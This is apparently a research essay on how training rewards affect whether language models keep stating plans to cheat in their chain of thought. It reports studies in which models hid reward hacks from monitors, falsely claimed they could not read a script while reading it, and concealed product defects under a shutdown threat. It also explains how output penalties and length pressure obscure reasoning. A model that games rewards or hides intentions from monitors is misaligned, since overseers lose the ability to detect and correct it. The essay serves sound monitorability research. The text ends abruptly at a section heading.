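If a correctness-only grader gives attempts B and C the same score, the plan stated in attempt B is as likely to stay in the reasoning as it would be if no grader read the reasoning. It may still disappear. In some experiments, models trained only on outcomes kept stating their plans to cheat. In others, they stopped stating them, or learned to cheat without ever having stated a plan to.

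### How a penalty on the output reaches the reasoning

After a model penalized for stating its plans learned to hide them, OpenAI proposed training only against monitors that see the output but not the chain of thought. Drori and colleagues tested this idea in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (ICLR 2026) and found that penalizing the output can still remove information from the reasoning, an effect they call feedback spillover.

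Stated intentions to cheat may disappear from ungraded reasoning for two reasons. First, the same network writes the reasoning and the output, so a model that learns to make its outputs look safe may generalize and make its reasoning look safe too. Second, when innocent-looking reasoning makes an innocent-looking output more likely, rewarding the output also reinforces the reasoning.

Suppose the model in the worked example reads the answer key, gives the right answer, and ends with a short note to the user. The right answer receives a reward of 1, and a grader subtracts 1 if the note mentions the key. If the note mentions the key 60% of the time when the reasoning states the plan and 10% of the time when it doesn't, the average reward is 0.4 with the plan and 0.9 without it. Leaving out the plan raises the average reward by 0.5, even though no grader reads the reasoning. Adding a step score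 for correctness alone would not change that gap if both versions received the same score.

In the researchers' most relevant experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, solved text puzzles in a terminal and submitted each answer by running a script. They altered the correct answers at random, so the model could succeed reliably only by reading the answer stored inside the script. They then penalized the model when its output mentioned doing this, as detected by either a search for the word "verifier" or a language-model judge. The model still submitted the right answer nearly every time, but its reasoning less often mentioned reading the script.

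In an earlier version with Qwen3-4B, the judge saw only the short explanation that the model gave with each command. In most attempts, the model claimed that it couldn't read the script while reading it in the same turn. It made no such claims in runs without the penalty. Average success was 11 percentage points lower with the judge's penalty, but that may partly reflect short training. A run four times as long reached 87%, compared with an average of 82.6% in the shorter runs.

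In another task, the researchers randomized the answers to multiple-choice questions and gave the right one in a hint, such as a remark that a professor had recommended it. When they penalized the model for mentioning the hint in its output, it also mentioned the hint much less often in its reasoning but kept using it. In a third task, a model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial and was penalized for writing out the expanded derivative in its output. The expanded form disappeared from its reasoning as well. A reader objected that the model wasn't hiding anything, because the unwanted behavior was writing the expanded form and the model had stopped doing that. The researchers agreed and now treat the task as evidence that an output penalty can change how a model reasons, not as a case of obfuscation.

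When readers asked whether the effect had been hard to produce, the researchers said that the word penalties worked on the first try and the judge penalty took a few attempts at the prompt. But the tasks were narrow, and the model could read a stored answer or follow a hint without writing anything down first. The results therefore don't conflict with earlier findings that models struggle to hide reasoning they need to complete a task.

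### Two ways to contain spillover

Let *T* be the task reward and *P* the penalty on the output. In its simplest form, the training update from one attempt is

(*T* − *P*) × [∇log π(reasoning) + ∇log π(output, given the reasoning)],

where each ∇log π term is the change in the model's parameters that makes that piece of text more likely. The penalty multiplies both terms, which is how it reaches the reasoning. "Reward targeting" removes *P* from the first term, so the reasoning learns only from the task reward. In the example with the note, both versions of the reasoning would then earn 1, and the tie would return.

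Reward targeting doesn't stop the penalty on the output from generalizing to the reasoning, because the penalty still changes parameters that the model uses to reason. A remedy called "mind and face" uses one model to write the reasoning and another to write the output, so the penalty changes only the output model's parameters.

In the terminal task, the two remedies together eliminated the spillover and kept the training reward high. In the polynomial task, they restored most of the missing text without lowering the reward. In the hint task, each remedy alone preserved mentions of the hint but lowered the reward, and with both in place the reward was close to zero. Drori and colleagues report that the remedies improved the balance between monitorability and performance overall, but a developer could not count on that improvement in a new setting.

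### Cheating that never reaches the text

Spillover requires a penalty, so in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt tested what happens without one, when the reward for the output favors the wrong thing. They gave three open models three tasks and defined two rewards for each task, a true reward that matched the instructions and a flawed one that did not. They trained one copy of each model on the true reward, as a control, and another on the flawed reward. The prompts were identical, so any difference in the reasoning had to come from training.

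A monitor read the instructions and the reasoning, but not the output, and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task. Each score in the table is the share of attempts the monitor flagged from the model with the flawed reward, multiplied by the share it cleared from the control. A perfect monitor would score 1. "Remedy" is a method described below, and all figures are averages over the three models.

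| Task | What the flawed reward favored | Hack rate, control | Hack rate, flawed reward | Monitor score | Monitor score with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Judge two equally good responses fairly | Preferring the one from Google's Gemini | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Solve a programming problem | Passing some tests but not all | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.82 |

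Across all tasks, the models with the flawed reward hacked in 87% of attempts, compared with 5% for the controls, and the monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks. On the word-limit task, outputs could be three times as long as the limit even when the reasoning before them was mainly about staying within it. On the programming task, the results depended heavily on the random seed. In some runs, the reasoning of the two gpt-oss models included a draft of the faulty solution, which the monitor could check, while in others it shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

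Hacking went from rare to routine while the monitor's scores stayed low throughout training, so no stated plan had to disappear. It is also unclear whether the models had a plan to state. The prompt did not describe what the reward favored, and an algorithm that reinforces long outputs can train a model to write at length without anything like a decision to cheat.

Yan and Hewitt showed that the reasoning still mattered by giving the trained models' reasoning to the original models and letting them write the outputs. On the word-limit task, the original models exceeded the limit 85% to 93% of the time, although the researchers had set the limit so that only about one in ten responses would normally exceed it. The reasoning contained a long list of topics to cover, and following it produced a long answer. A monitor looking for a stated intention to cheat would usually miss this.

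Replacing the GPT-4.1 mini monitor with the stronger, newer GPT-5.6 Luna raised the average score by only 0.12, and the gain was not reliable on the judging task, where the reasoning rarely discussed which company's model had written a response. The effect did not require the contradiction between instructions and reward. When the researchers removed the word limit from the prompt, monitoring got worse for two models and better for the third, which had begun listing even more topics.

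The researchers address this by telling the model what the reward favors. After a first training run, a language model compares outputs that earned high and low rewards and proposes eight descriptions of the reward. The researchers keep the description that most increases an untrained model's reward when added to the prompt. They then include it in half of the prompts in a new run, and train the model to produce the resulting attempts without it. Including it in every prompt failed in early experiments because nearly all the reasoning mentioned the reward, whether the attempt scored well or badly. Training therefore did not favor the attempts that mentioned it.

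With this training, the average monitor score rose by 42 points, from 0.17 to 0.59. A stricter score, which also penalizes the monitor for flagging failed hacks, rose by 24 points, from 0.13 to 0.37. The two scores differ most on the programming task. There, a model might write "We need to produce buggy solution" and then produce code that fails every test. The flawed reward required at least one passing test, so the stricter score counts the monitor's warning as a false alarm.

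The remedy makes hacking visible but not much rarer. The models still hacked in 79% of attempts, though a developer who reads that a model is trying to write faulty code at least knows what to fix. The remedy also requires a complete training run under the flawed reward to identify the flaw. It also led the monitor to flag honest attempts by the control models more often, especially on the judging task, where the true reward favored an exact tie and the models stated that aim in their reasoning regardless of quality.

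### When ungraded reasoning stays informative

In other outcome-only runs, models kept mentioning their cheating. In the coding experiment by Baker and colleagues, a model with no grader reading its reasoning announced its cheats more openly as training continued. Google reports a similar result in the safety document for its Gemini 4 Argon model, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. In a small run where the training process could see the model's thoughts, the share of hacks the model carried out silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google removed that access, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant.

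The amount of talk about hacking can stay the same while the model discloses less per hack. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26% in the run with access. If hacking rose as much in the comparison run and the amount of talk stayed the same, talk per hack fell by about a fifth, which would still be a much smaller drop than in the run with access.

In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) studied outcome training more systematically. They trained two small models on mathematics, code, science and instruction following, separately and in combinations, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. They then added hints to test questions and had a monitor read the reasoning to judge whether a hint had influenced the answer. Their score again multiplies the share of cases caught by the share correctly cleared.

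Monitorability usually rose early and then leveled off or declined slightly. Training on mathematics alone raised the score by up to 0.11 in the first 300 steps, but the score fell 0.04 from that peak over the next 500. Training on science raised it by 0.06 in the first period and didn't raise it further in the second, while training on a mix of all four kinds of data raised it by 0.15 and then by another 0.09. The early gains are somewhat overstated because they use the best score in the first 300 steps, and the best of several noisy measurements tends to be too high.

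Instruction-following data improved monitorability the most. When Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the other three kinds of data and then on instruction following, its score peaked at 0.64, compared with 0.54 without the instruction-following data. Training the same model only on science slightly lowered its monitorability on science questions and substantially lowered it on code. Better task performance did not reliably come with more transparent reasoning, so developers can't assume that training a model to reason more accurately will also make its reasoning more transparent.

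Like correctness-only step grading, the rewards in these runs depended on correctness, but of the answer rather than the steps. The rewards did not favor hiding a hint, yet monitorability still fell on some data. The same decline could occur with a step grader that scored only validity, without the grader causing it.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2026 study by OpenAI researchers, gives further reason for moderate optimism. It found that frontier models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor. Xiong and colleagues cite its results as an earlier example of the pattern they observed, in which monitorability improves early in outcome training but doesn't keep improving.

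### Why the results differ

The main difference may be where the information about the cheat comes from. In the tests by Xiong and colleagues, it was a hint in the prompt. They link the gains in monitorability to more uniform responses and greater attention to the prompt, rather than to the answer depending more on the reasoning. A model that pays more attention to its prompt would plausibly mention a hint there more often. In the experiments by Yan and Hewitt, the prompt contained no information about the reward's flaw, and the models mostly reasoned about what was in the prompt. Adding a description of the flaw to the prompt made them write about it.

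This can't be the whole explanation. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic put the cue in the prompt and rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers it pointed to. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) recounts that the models often made up false justifications instead of mentioning the shortcut. Even in Anthropic's tests without that reward, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

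What the model writes before training also matters, because outcome rewards can reinforce a stated plan only if the model sometimes states one, as Baker and colleagues' model did. Preferring one company's responses or writing too much doesn't require a plan, and Yan and Hewitt's models rarely wrote one, so training had few stated plans to reinforce. For small cheats like these, an unstated intention is probably the normal result of outcome training. Models should be more likely to keep stating their plans for cheats that take several steps to work out, but none of these studies tested frontier models on hacks that they could not carry out without writing down a plan.

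### Can a model control what it writes?

Even if a reward favors hiding a plan, a model has to be able to keep the plan out of its reasoning. OpenAI measures this ability, which it calls controllability, by asking models to follow instructions about their chain of thought. A model might have to answer a genetics question without writing "chromosome" in its reasoning, or reason only in lowercase letters.

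In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that no current frontier model it tested followed instructions about what to write in its reasoning more than 15.4% of the time. An older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, followed them 36.1% of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. Models were much better at following such instructions in their final outputs. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", wrote in its reasoning that it had used the word and then used it four more times. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised compliance by at most four percentage points.

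Outcome training seemed to help as well. OpenAI followed an open 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3, through reinforcement learning on mathematics, and the model's controllability fell by more than a factor of ten. Models also had less control when they reasoned for longer.

By November, OpenAI's researchers were less reassuring. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase controllability. They also find that better pretraining and some architecture changes let models solve more problems without written reasoning. They expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

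Newer models fit this picture to some extent. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* describes GPT-6 Astra as much better than its predecessor at controlling its reasoning and at working without it. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said Claude Mythos 5.1 controls its chain of thought on request better than earlier Claude models. But the trend isn't uniform across companies. Cheng notes that in October 2026 the older Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored higher than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the test did not yet exist.

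The March and November findings can both be true, because reinforcement learning can involve different training tasks. OLMo-3 trained only on mathematics, which doesn't reward a model for following instructions about how to reason, so it may have stopped following them. A frontier model trains on many kinds of tasks, and practice at following instructions could carry over to instructions about its reasoning. If so, the instruction-following data that made hints easier to detect in Xiong and colleagues' study might also make a model better at hiding things on request. No published experiment has measured both effects in the same run.

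Length may also explain part of the difference. If training makes a model reason for longer, its control should fall, and a monitor will usually have more to read. Training that shortens the reasoning should have the opposite effects. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought are shorter and less informative. Shorter reasoning also needs less computation. Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI work in which a smaller model with long reasoning sometimes matched a larger one with short reasoning and was easier to monitor, but needed more computation.

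Pretraining data could matter too. *Astra is hard to monitor* notes that newer models may have been trained on many accounts of AI companies monitoring chains of thought, a possibility that OpenAI's explanation of Astra's results leaves out. Such knowledge could affect a model's reasoning before any grader scores an attempt.

Controllability measures an ability, so a high score doesn't show that a model is hiding anything. According to Inc. Russia, models with more control were no better at evading monitors in some of OpenAI's November tests. A low score doesn't guarantee that a model's intentions will appear in its reasoning, since the models Yan and Hewitt trained didn't need to suppress a plan they had never written. Control matters most when some reward already favors leaving intentions unstated, as an output penalty does through spillover. Offsetting that pressure would take a reward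 that favors disclosure, such as the reward for informative reasoning described in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026).

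## Where do graders with mixed criteria fall?

Developers often reward several things at once. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists efficiency, safety, coherence and logic among the preferences that developers have turned into rewards, and notes that they usually add up the scores. A developer can learn little from a label such as "reasoning quality" about whether the total gives a model a reason to hide a plan to cheat, but can find out with a simple test.

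### The deletion test

The test starts from a transcript in which the model states a plan to cheat, like attempt B. The developer deletes that sentence, keeps the actions, the answer and the mathematics fixed, and grades both versions. The result is

Δ = reward without the sentence − reward with it.

If Δ is positive, the model gets more reward by leaving out its plan to cheat, so the grader penalizes stated intentions even if its developers never meant it to. If Δ is zero, the grader gives the model no incentive to either state or hide the plan. If Δ is negative, the model gets more reward by stating it.

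Language-model graders can give the same text different scores, so the developer needs many transcripts and several gradings of each. Deleting a harmless sentence of the same length from the same place shows how much of Δ comes from length alone. The developer can also reword the plan instead of deleting it, for example by calling the cheat a "workaround". If that raises the score, the grader rewards euphemism, which may mislead a monitor almost as much as leaving the plan out.

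The test keeps the output fixed, so it can't detect the spillover described in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, where penalizing the output changes reasoning that nobody grades.

### Judges of overall quality

A judge that reads the whole transcript and scores its overall quality will probably give a positive Δ. It may penalize the stated plan to cheat, or it may use the plan as evidence that the answer came from a file and penalize the cheating itself. Developers sometimes expose reasoning to such judges by accident.

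The plan gives the judge less new information when the judge can also see the commands. Suppose the judge gives attempt B 0.3 out of 1. If it can't see the commands, it might score attempt C as honest work and give it 0.9, so Δ is 0.6. If it can see that both attempts opened the key, it might give C 0.35, so Δ is only 0.05. These invented scores illustrate why a judge that sees the actions should put less pressure on the reasoning.

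Grading reasoning on how complete and readable it looks is no safeguard either. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* used a language model to score the trained models' reasoning from 0 to 4 on coverage, meaning how fully the text explains the way to the answer. Compared with training on the task reward alone, also penalizing flagged reasoning raised coverage from 2.13 to 3.27 on the mathematics task with the faulty checker and from 0.81 to 1.67 on the Python problems. Yet the penalty made the monitor less accurate on both tasks, so a judge that rewarded apparent completeness would have preferred the more misleading reasoning.

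### Brevity, relevance and tone

A length penalty rewards any deletion, so deleting a harmless sentence raises the score as much as deleting a plan to cheat of the same length. This penalty can still make reasoning less useful to a monitor. Bakker and Anwar trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to answer science questions with shorter reasoning. A language-model judge gave the reasoning a single score from 0 to 4 for coverage and readability. On held-out science questions, the average fell from 3.79 to 3.62 after 100 training steps and to 3.48 after 200. On competition mathematics, it fell from 3.87 to 3.63 after 200 steps.

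*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes a sharper loss on a task where a model had to track coin flips. Under a length penalty, the model began using abbreviations that left it ambiguous what the model was reasoning about.

Bakker and Anwar's length penalty depended on the answer being correct. This keeps a model from earning reward for short wrong answers, but it doesn't prevent a stated plan from being penalized. A copied answer is also correct, so attempt B would still lose reward for the length of its plan.

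A grader that scores relevance would usually give a positive Δ, because a plan to open a file doesn't help derive a sum. *P2S* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues) describes an indirect way to score something similar on reading comprehension and medical questions. Given the right answer, the model writes several chains of reasoning, and the chain that makes that answer most likely becomes the reference. In a new attempt, a step scores higher if the reasoning up to that point makes some remaining part of the reference more likely. A plan to read an answer key would probably make an honest derivation less likely to follow, so it should lower the score.

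However, Zhong and colleagues use this step reward only when every attempt at a problem fails. If any attempt succeeds, all correctly formatted attempts get only the outcome reward. Attempts B, C and D in the worked example all succeed, so Δ would be zero. The references are a weaker point of the method, because the model writes them already knowing the answer. Models invent derivations for copied answers in the same way.

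A grader that scores tone might accept a plan when it is worded neutrally and penalize the same plan when the wording sounds dishonest. The rewording variant is the better test for this kind of grader. GPT-6 Astra tends to present workarounds as normal restructuring, which would probably score well with such a grader.

### Correctness judges that can read the plan

A language model told to judge only correctness may still score the sentence that states a plan, or give lower scores to the steps that follow it. A developer can distinguish these effects by moving the plan after the last mathematical step. Many step graders read only the text up to the step they are scoring, so they would then score the mathematics without seeing the plan. If Δ is large with the plan in its original place but near zero with the plan at the end, the plan was lowering the scores for the mathematics.

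The result also depends on which sentence the developer deletes, because a grader may ignore a sentence that states a plan to read the answer key but reject one that cites the key as a reason for the answer.

Hiding information from a judge is more reliable than telling the judge to ignore it. In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) used one language model in two separate judging calls. In the first, the model sees the final answer without the reasoning, so its verdict can't depend on whether the reasoning states a plan. In the second, it sees the reasoning without the final answer.

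### Why a small weight can create strong pressure

Suppose a developer deliberately combines validity with a small penalty for stated plans:

*R* = *O* + 0.5 × (0.8 × validity + 0.2 × clean intent).

Clean intent is 1 if the reasoning contains no plan to cheat and 0 if it does. It contributes at most 0.1 to a maximum reward of 1.5, which looks negligible. If four attempts all reach the right answer through valid steps but one states a plan to cheat, that one gets 1.4 and the other three get 1.5.

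The average is 1.475, so the open attempt is 0.075 below it and the silent ones are each 0.025 above it. The original GRPO then divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, about 0.043, which gives advantages of −1.73 for the open attempt and +0.58 for each silent one.

A smaller weight would not change these numbers. If clean intent contributed 0.001 instead of 0.1, the differences from the average would be a hundred times smaller, but so would the standard deviation. A group with one wrong answer and three right ones, graded only on the outcome, also gets −1.73 and +0.58. An attempt that states a plan to cheat is therefore penalized as much in its group as the wrong answer is in this one.

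More generally, if one attempt out of *n* scores lower than the rest by any amount and the others tie, its advantage is −√(*n* − 1) and theirs is 1/√(*n* − 1). With 64 attempts, these are about −7.9 and +0.13. (Some software uses a slightly different formula for the standard deviation, which gives −1.5 and +0.5 in the group of four. The size of the gap still doesn't matter.)

Liu and colleagues point out the same loss of information in groups of two attempts, where each attempt is scored on two yes-or-no rewards. Attempts with total rewards of 0 and 1 get the same advantages as attempts with totals of 0 and 2.

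### When other differences drown the penalty

The result changes when attempts also differ in other ways, such as whether they succeed. With the earlier lenient step scores, attempts A to D earn 0.42, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.5 under the mixed reward. Attempt A's failure raises the standard deviation to about 0.455, and the advantages become −1.73, +0.43, +0.65 and +0.65. Training now reinforces the open cheat in attempt B, though less than it reinforces C and D.

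*Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting music into programs, describes this as a general risk of adding rewards before scaling them. A component that varies a lot can dominate the advantage even when the others have substantial weight.

The penalty for stating a plan is therefore strongest, relative to the rest of the reward, on problems where every attempt succeeds. These include problems where the model has learned a cheat that always works, which is where a developer most needs the plan to stay visible. Problems where every attempt succeeds may become more common as training goes on. In a run that rewarded both correct tool use and correct formatting, *SAW* (2026) found that the relative variation in correctness fell to near zero early on, while the variation in formatting stayed much higher for most of training. A score for clean intent could likewise dominate the training signal once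 correctness stops varying.

Random grading errors also weaken the pressure. If they give otherwise equal attempts scores with a standard deviation of 0.05, a penalty of 0.001 changes the advantage by only about 0.02. Many implementations also add a small constant to the standard deviation, which limits how much a tiny gap in scores can be magnified. But the errors average out over many groups, while the penalty always pushes in the same direction.

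Rewards can also cancel each other. If an attempt loses 0.1 for stating a plan but gains 0.1 for a fuller explanation, its total ends up close to those of other attempts. Dividing by the small standard deviation of these totals then magnifies the remaining random differences. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) warns of this effect when components of a reward move in opposite directions.

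### Changing the calculation

Dropping the division restores the effect of the developer's weight. Liu and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3.2 did this, as *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* recommends. Their method, GDPO, scales each reward separately within the group, applies the weights, adds the results and rescales the advantages across the whole batch.

The table shows how much higher the advantage is for a silent success than for an attempt that states a plan. The GDPO figures use weights of 1 for the outcome, 0.4 for validity and 0.1 for clean intent, and leave out the final rescaling.

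| How the algorithm computes advantages | Every attempt succeeds | Attempts A to D |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracts the average only | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Divides the total by its standard deviation | 2.31 | 0.22 |
| Scales each reward separately (GDPO) | 0.23 | 0.23 |

GDPO outperformed GRPO in tests on tool use, mathematics and code. Dropping the division worked less well. On the tool-use task, the model learned to make correct calls but did not reliably learn the required format, possibly because the format reward had a much smaller range than the correctness reward and so lost influence without the division. That loss of influence would be a defect for a developer who wants correct formatting, but it would help keep an unintended penalty on stated plans small.

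Neither calculation changes the sign of Δ. Liu and colleagues also found that when one objective is much easier than the others, a model often concentrates on it regardless of the weights. Leaving out a sentence is easy, so a low weight may not prevent a model from learning to do it.

They recommend making the easier reward conditional on the harder one. A developer could give the clean-intent reward only if there is no cheating in the command log. Attempts B and C would then both score 1.4 and attempt D would score 1.5, so Δ would be zero and honest work would score highest. But a developer who can check the log that reliably could penalize the cheating itself instead.

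### When "honesty" means admitting a problem

When a rubric scores validity and honesty together, deleting a plan to cheat from the reasoning can raise or lower the score, depending on the definition of honesty. Deletion raises the score if honesty means that the reasoning contains no dishonest plans, and lowers it if honesty means that the model accurately reports what it did.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* rewards a model for reporting accurately on its own proofs. The prompt says that the worst response is a wrong solution that the model claims is correct, and asks the model to point out flaws it can't fix. The model grades its own proof as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors or omitted details, or 0 for fatal flaws. The reward for this self-assessment, which has a weight of 0.24, is the closeness of the model's grade to the verifier's, multiplied by a second score for whether the flaws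 the model names are real and justify its grade.

Suppose a proof has a fatal flaw that the verifier catches. A model that grades its proof 0 and explains the flaw correctly earns 0.24. If the developer deletes the explanation but keeps the grade, the check on the named flaws should give a lower score. A score of 0.5 would cut the reward to 0.12 (Δ = −0.12), and a score of 0 would cut it to 0 (Δ = −0.24), so this part of the reward favors admitting the flaw.

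The check on the named flaws is important because a grader can give the right grade for made-up reasons. DeepSeek found this weakness in its verifier and added the check to the verifier's training. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as scored by the checking model, then rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades were no less accurate.

This reward covers flaws in a proof but not how the model found it. If a model reads an answer key and then writes a complete proof, there is no mathematical flaw to report, and admitting that it used the key doesn't increase the reward. The prompt also includes a threat to penalize cheating. No term in the published reward depends on whether the model states a plan to cheat, so the threat doesn't affect Δ, although it could still affect what the model writes.

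### Paying a model to disclose an influence

Fu and colleagues reward disclosure more directly. Each training prompt contains something meant to influence the answer, such as a suggested answer or an incentive to deceive. The judges check whether the answer matches the outcome the influence favors, and whether the reasoning names the influence as a reason and commits to that outcome.

| | Reasoning attributes the outcome to the influence | Reasoning does not |
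|---|---|---|
| Answer matches the favored outcome | +4 | −2 |
| Answer does not match it | −2 | 0 |

If the answer matches and the developer deletes the disclosure, the reward falls from +4 to −2, so Δ is −6, which is a strong incentive to disclose.

The table also rewards the misbehavior. If the favored outcome is copying the answer key, attempt B earns +4, C earns −2, and the honest attempts A and D earn 0. The average is 0.5, so the advantages are +3.5 for B, −2.5 for C and −0.5 for A and D. Training would favor open cheating over honest work. To offset this, a developer would need to add a large enough reward for honest behavior.

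Fu and colleagues tested three models on 12 kinds of tasks, each with three monitors. Their score is an estimate of how often the monitor catches an influence, multiplied by the share of unaffected answers it clears. With one monitor, reinforcement learning on this reward raised Mistral Small 3.2's score from 45.8 to 76.3 out of 100, but raised Qwen3.5-9B's by only 0.8 points.

These scores are hard to interpret because a model might have given the favored answer without the hint. Suppose a model gives that answer 50% of the time with the hint and 20% without it. At least 60% of its favored answers with the hint then depend on the hint. If the monitor flags 54% of all the favored answers, it could be catching anywhere from 23% to 90% of those the hint caused. Fu and colleagues computed scores from both ends of this range. Reinforcement learning raised both scores for every combination of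 model and monitor, though the smallest gain was only 0.07 points.

The influences were all in the prompt, so these results don't show whether the models would also disclose a cheat they had discovered themselves. Fu and colleagues also didn't test models told to hide their reasoning or evade a monitor.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Bakker and Anwar use the reward from *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, which is higher when the model's reasoning makes its output easier to predict. This avoids judging intentions. If stating a plan makes the model more likely to open the answer key, deleting the plan makes that action harder to predict. The reward then falls, so Δ is negative.

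Bakker and Anwar used only this reward, in a separate stage after other training. They capped it at each group's 75th percentile so that training discourages unusually uninformative reasoning more than it rewards unusual openness. For example, if 15 attempts are equally uninformative and one states its plan, the cap removes that attempt's extra reward.

A further constraint limits how much training can change the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning. Without it, a model could make its outputs predictable by giving ordinary phrases meanings hidden from the monitor. The algorithm applies the reward for informativeness only to the reasoning and the constraint only to the output.

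The method barely rewards stating a plan if the model cheats regardless of what it writes. Suppose the model opens the key with probability 0.99 after stating the plan and 0.95 otherwise. In a group of 16, stating the plan adds only about 0.04 to the reward before the cap and any rescaling, compared with 1.39 in the earlier example, where the probabilities were 0.8 and 0.2.

### Three models with degraded reasoning

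Bakker and Anwar tested whether this training could restore reasoning that other training had made less informative. They started with the GPT-OSS-120B model that they had trained for 200 steps to shorten its reasoning. On the science questions, the new training recovered 56% of the lost monitorability score and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the score and kept 73% of the reduction.

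Another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had learned to pass visible Python tests while evading a monitor. The last was a version of GPT-OSS-120B acting as a customer-support agent. Training documents had taught it to conceal product defects, then described a monitor that read its reasoning and a threat to shut it down if it was caught. Although the documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning, the model's reasoning became less open about the concealment.

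| Model and misbehavior | Misbehavior before | Misbehavior after | Share caught before | Share caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B: code that fails hidden tests | 86.3% | 26.6% | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B: denying a defect that exists | 55.6% | 24.5% | 39.5% | 93.1% |

In 1,000 attempts at the Python problems, undetected hacks would fall from about 851 to 167, mostly because the model cheated less. When the researchers combined one version's reasoning with the other's code writing, they found that the trained model mostly produced reasoning that the original model would already have turned into correct code. Cheating less is a better result than cheating openly, but it isn't the same as learning to disclose the remaining cheats, and the monitor still missed more than 60% of those.

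Without the constraint, hacking fell further, to 10.7%, and the monitor caught 54.5% of the remaining hacks. But the monitor also flagged 20.1% of the attempts that weren't hacks, compared with 3.9% with the constraint, and the share of correct solutions was 20.7% instead of 48.6%.

The method also made models that had not been degraded easier to monitor. On three safety tests, two monitors became better at predicting from partial reasoning whether a response would be unsafe. However, the reasoning roughly doubled in length on a test of ethical judgments. The researchers had deliberately caused the failures in the three degraded models, so it remains unknown whether the method would help with failures that arise naturally in stronger agents. It is also unknown whether the gains would survive further training.

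A model could also exploit this reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. A revised version of *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* describes training GPT-OSS-120B with a prompt explaining that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The reasoning contained the answer at least twice in 55.1% of attempts, compared with 3.8% under the ordinary prompt. The paper reports that this made little difference to the measured informativeness, and a judge identified deliberate exploitation in only about 1% of attempts. Still, writing "2,418" twice helps predict the answer without revealing that the number came from a file.

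### Grading only part of the reasoning

Another way to protect a stated plan is to leave part of the model's text ungraded. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, the graders read the final response, which contains the proof and the self-assessment, but not the thinking that precedes it. Deleting a plan from the thinking therefore gives a Δ of zero, while admitting a flaw in the final response can still earn reward. This resembles Baker and colleagues' suggestion that developers might supervise only part of a chain of thought.

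The developer should also test whether the score rises when a plan moves from the graded part to the ungraded part. If it does, training rewards the model for keeping its plans in the ungraded part. This does little harm as long as a monitor reads that part, but it would be a serious problem if the developer deleted it or monitored only the polished response.

Grading can still affect text that is left ungraded. If the grader penalizes a proof for mentioning the answer key or containing an unexplained result, the penalty can also affect the plan in the ungraded thinking that led to that proof, and the deletion test won't detect this.

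### Classifying graders by sign and size

In the table, Δ is the change in reward after deleting a stated plan, unless the row names a different sentence. The sign of Δ shows the direction of the grader's incentive. Developers can judge the incentive's strength by comparing Δ with the spread of rewards in groups where every attempt succeeds, because a Δ that is small relative to the maximum reward can still account for most of the reward differences in those groups.

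| Grader | Sign of Δ | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 for a stated plan | Positive | 1 |
| Mixed reward with 0.2 for clean intent | Positive | 0.1, but division by the standard deviation can magnify it |
| Judge of overall quality | Probably positive | Probably smaller if the judge sees the actions |
| Relevance grader | Usually positive | Depends on how it scores off-topic sentences |
| Length penalty | Positive | The same as for any sentence of that length |
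| Language model told to judge only correctness | Zero or positive | Requires measurement |
| Proof checker, or a step grader that skips the plan | Zero | None |
| Grader of the final response, with the plan in ungraded thinking | Zero | None directly, but spillover is possible |
| Reward for informative reasoning (Bakker and Anwar) | Usually negative | Depends on how much the plan changes what the model does |
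| Self-assessment reward (*DeepSeekMath-V2*), for an admitted flaw | Negative if the verifier catches the flaw | Up to 0.24 |
| Disclosure reward (Fu and colleagues), for an admitted influence | Negative if the answer matches the favored outcome | 6 |

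## Do developers' rules on grading reasoning separate the two kinds of reward?

The main public statements on grading reasoning do not distinguish between graders based on whether the reward would change if a stated plan to cheat were deleted. In 2023 OpenAI recommended grading every step for correctness. By 2025 its researchers were warning about strong pressure on the reasoning in general, and in September 2026 the company advised keeping the reasoning away from automated graders. No developer commits in these statements to rewarding valid steps while leaving stated plans to cheat ungraded.

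### From a negative tax to a positive one

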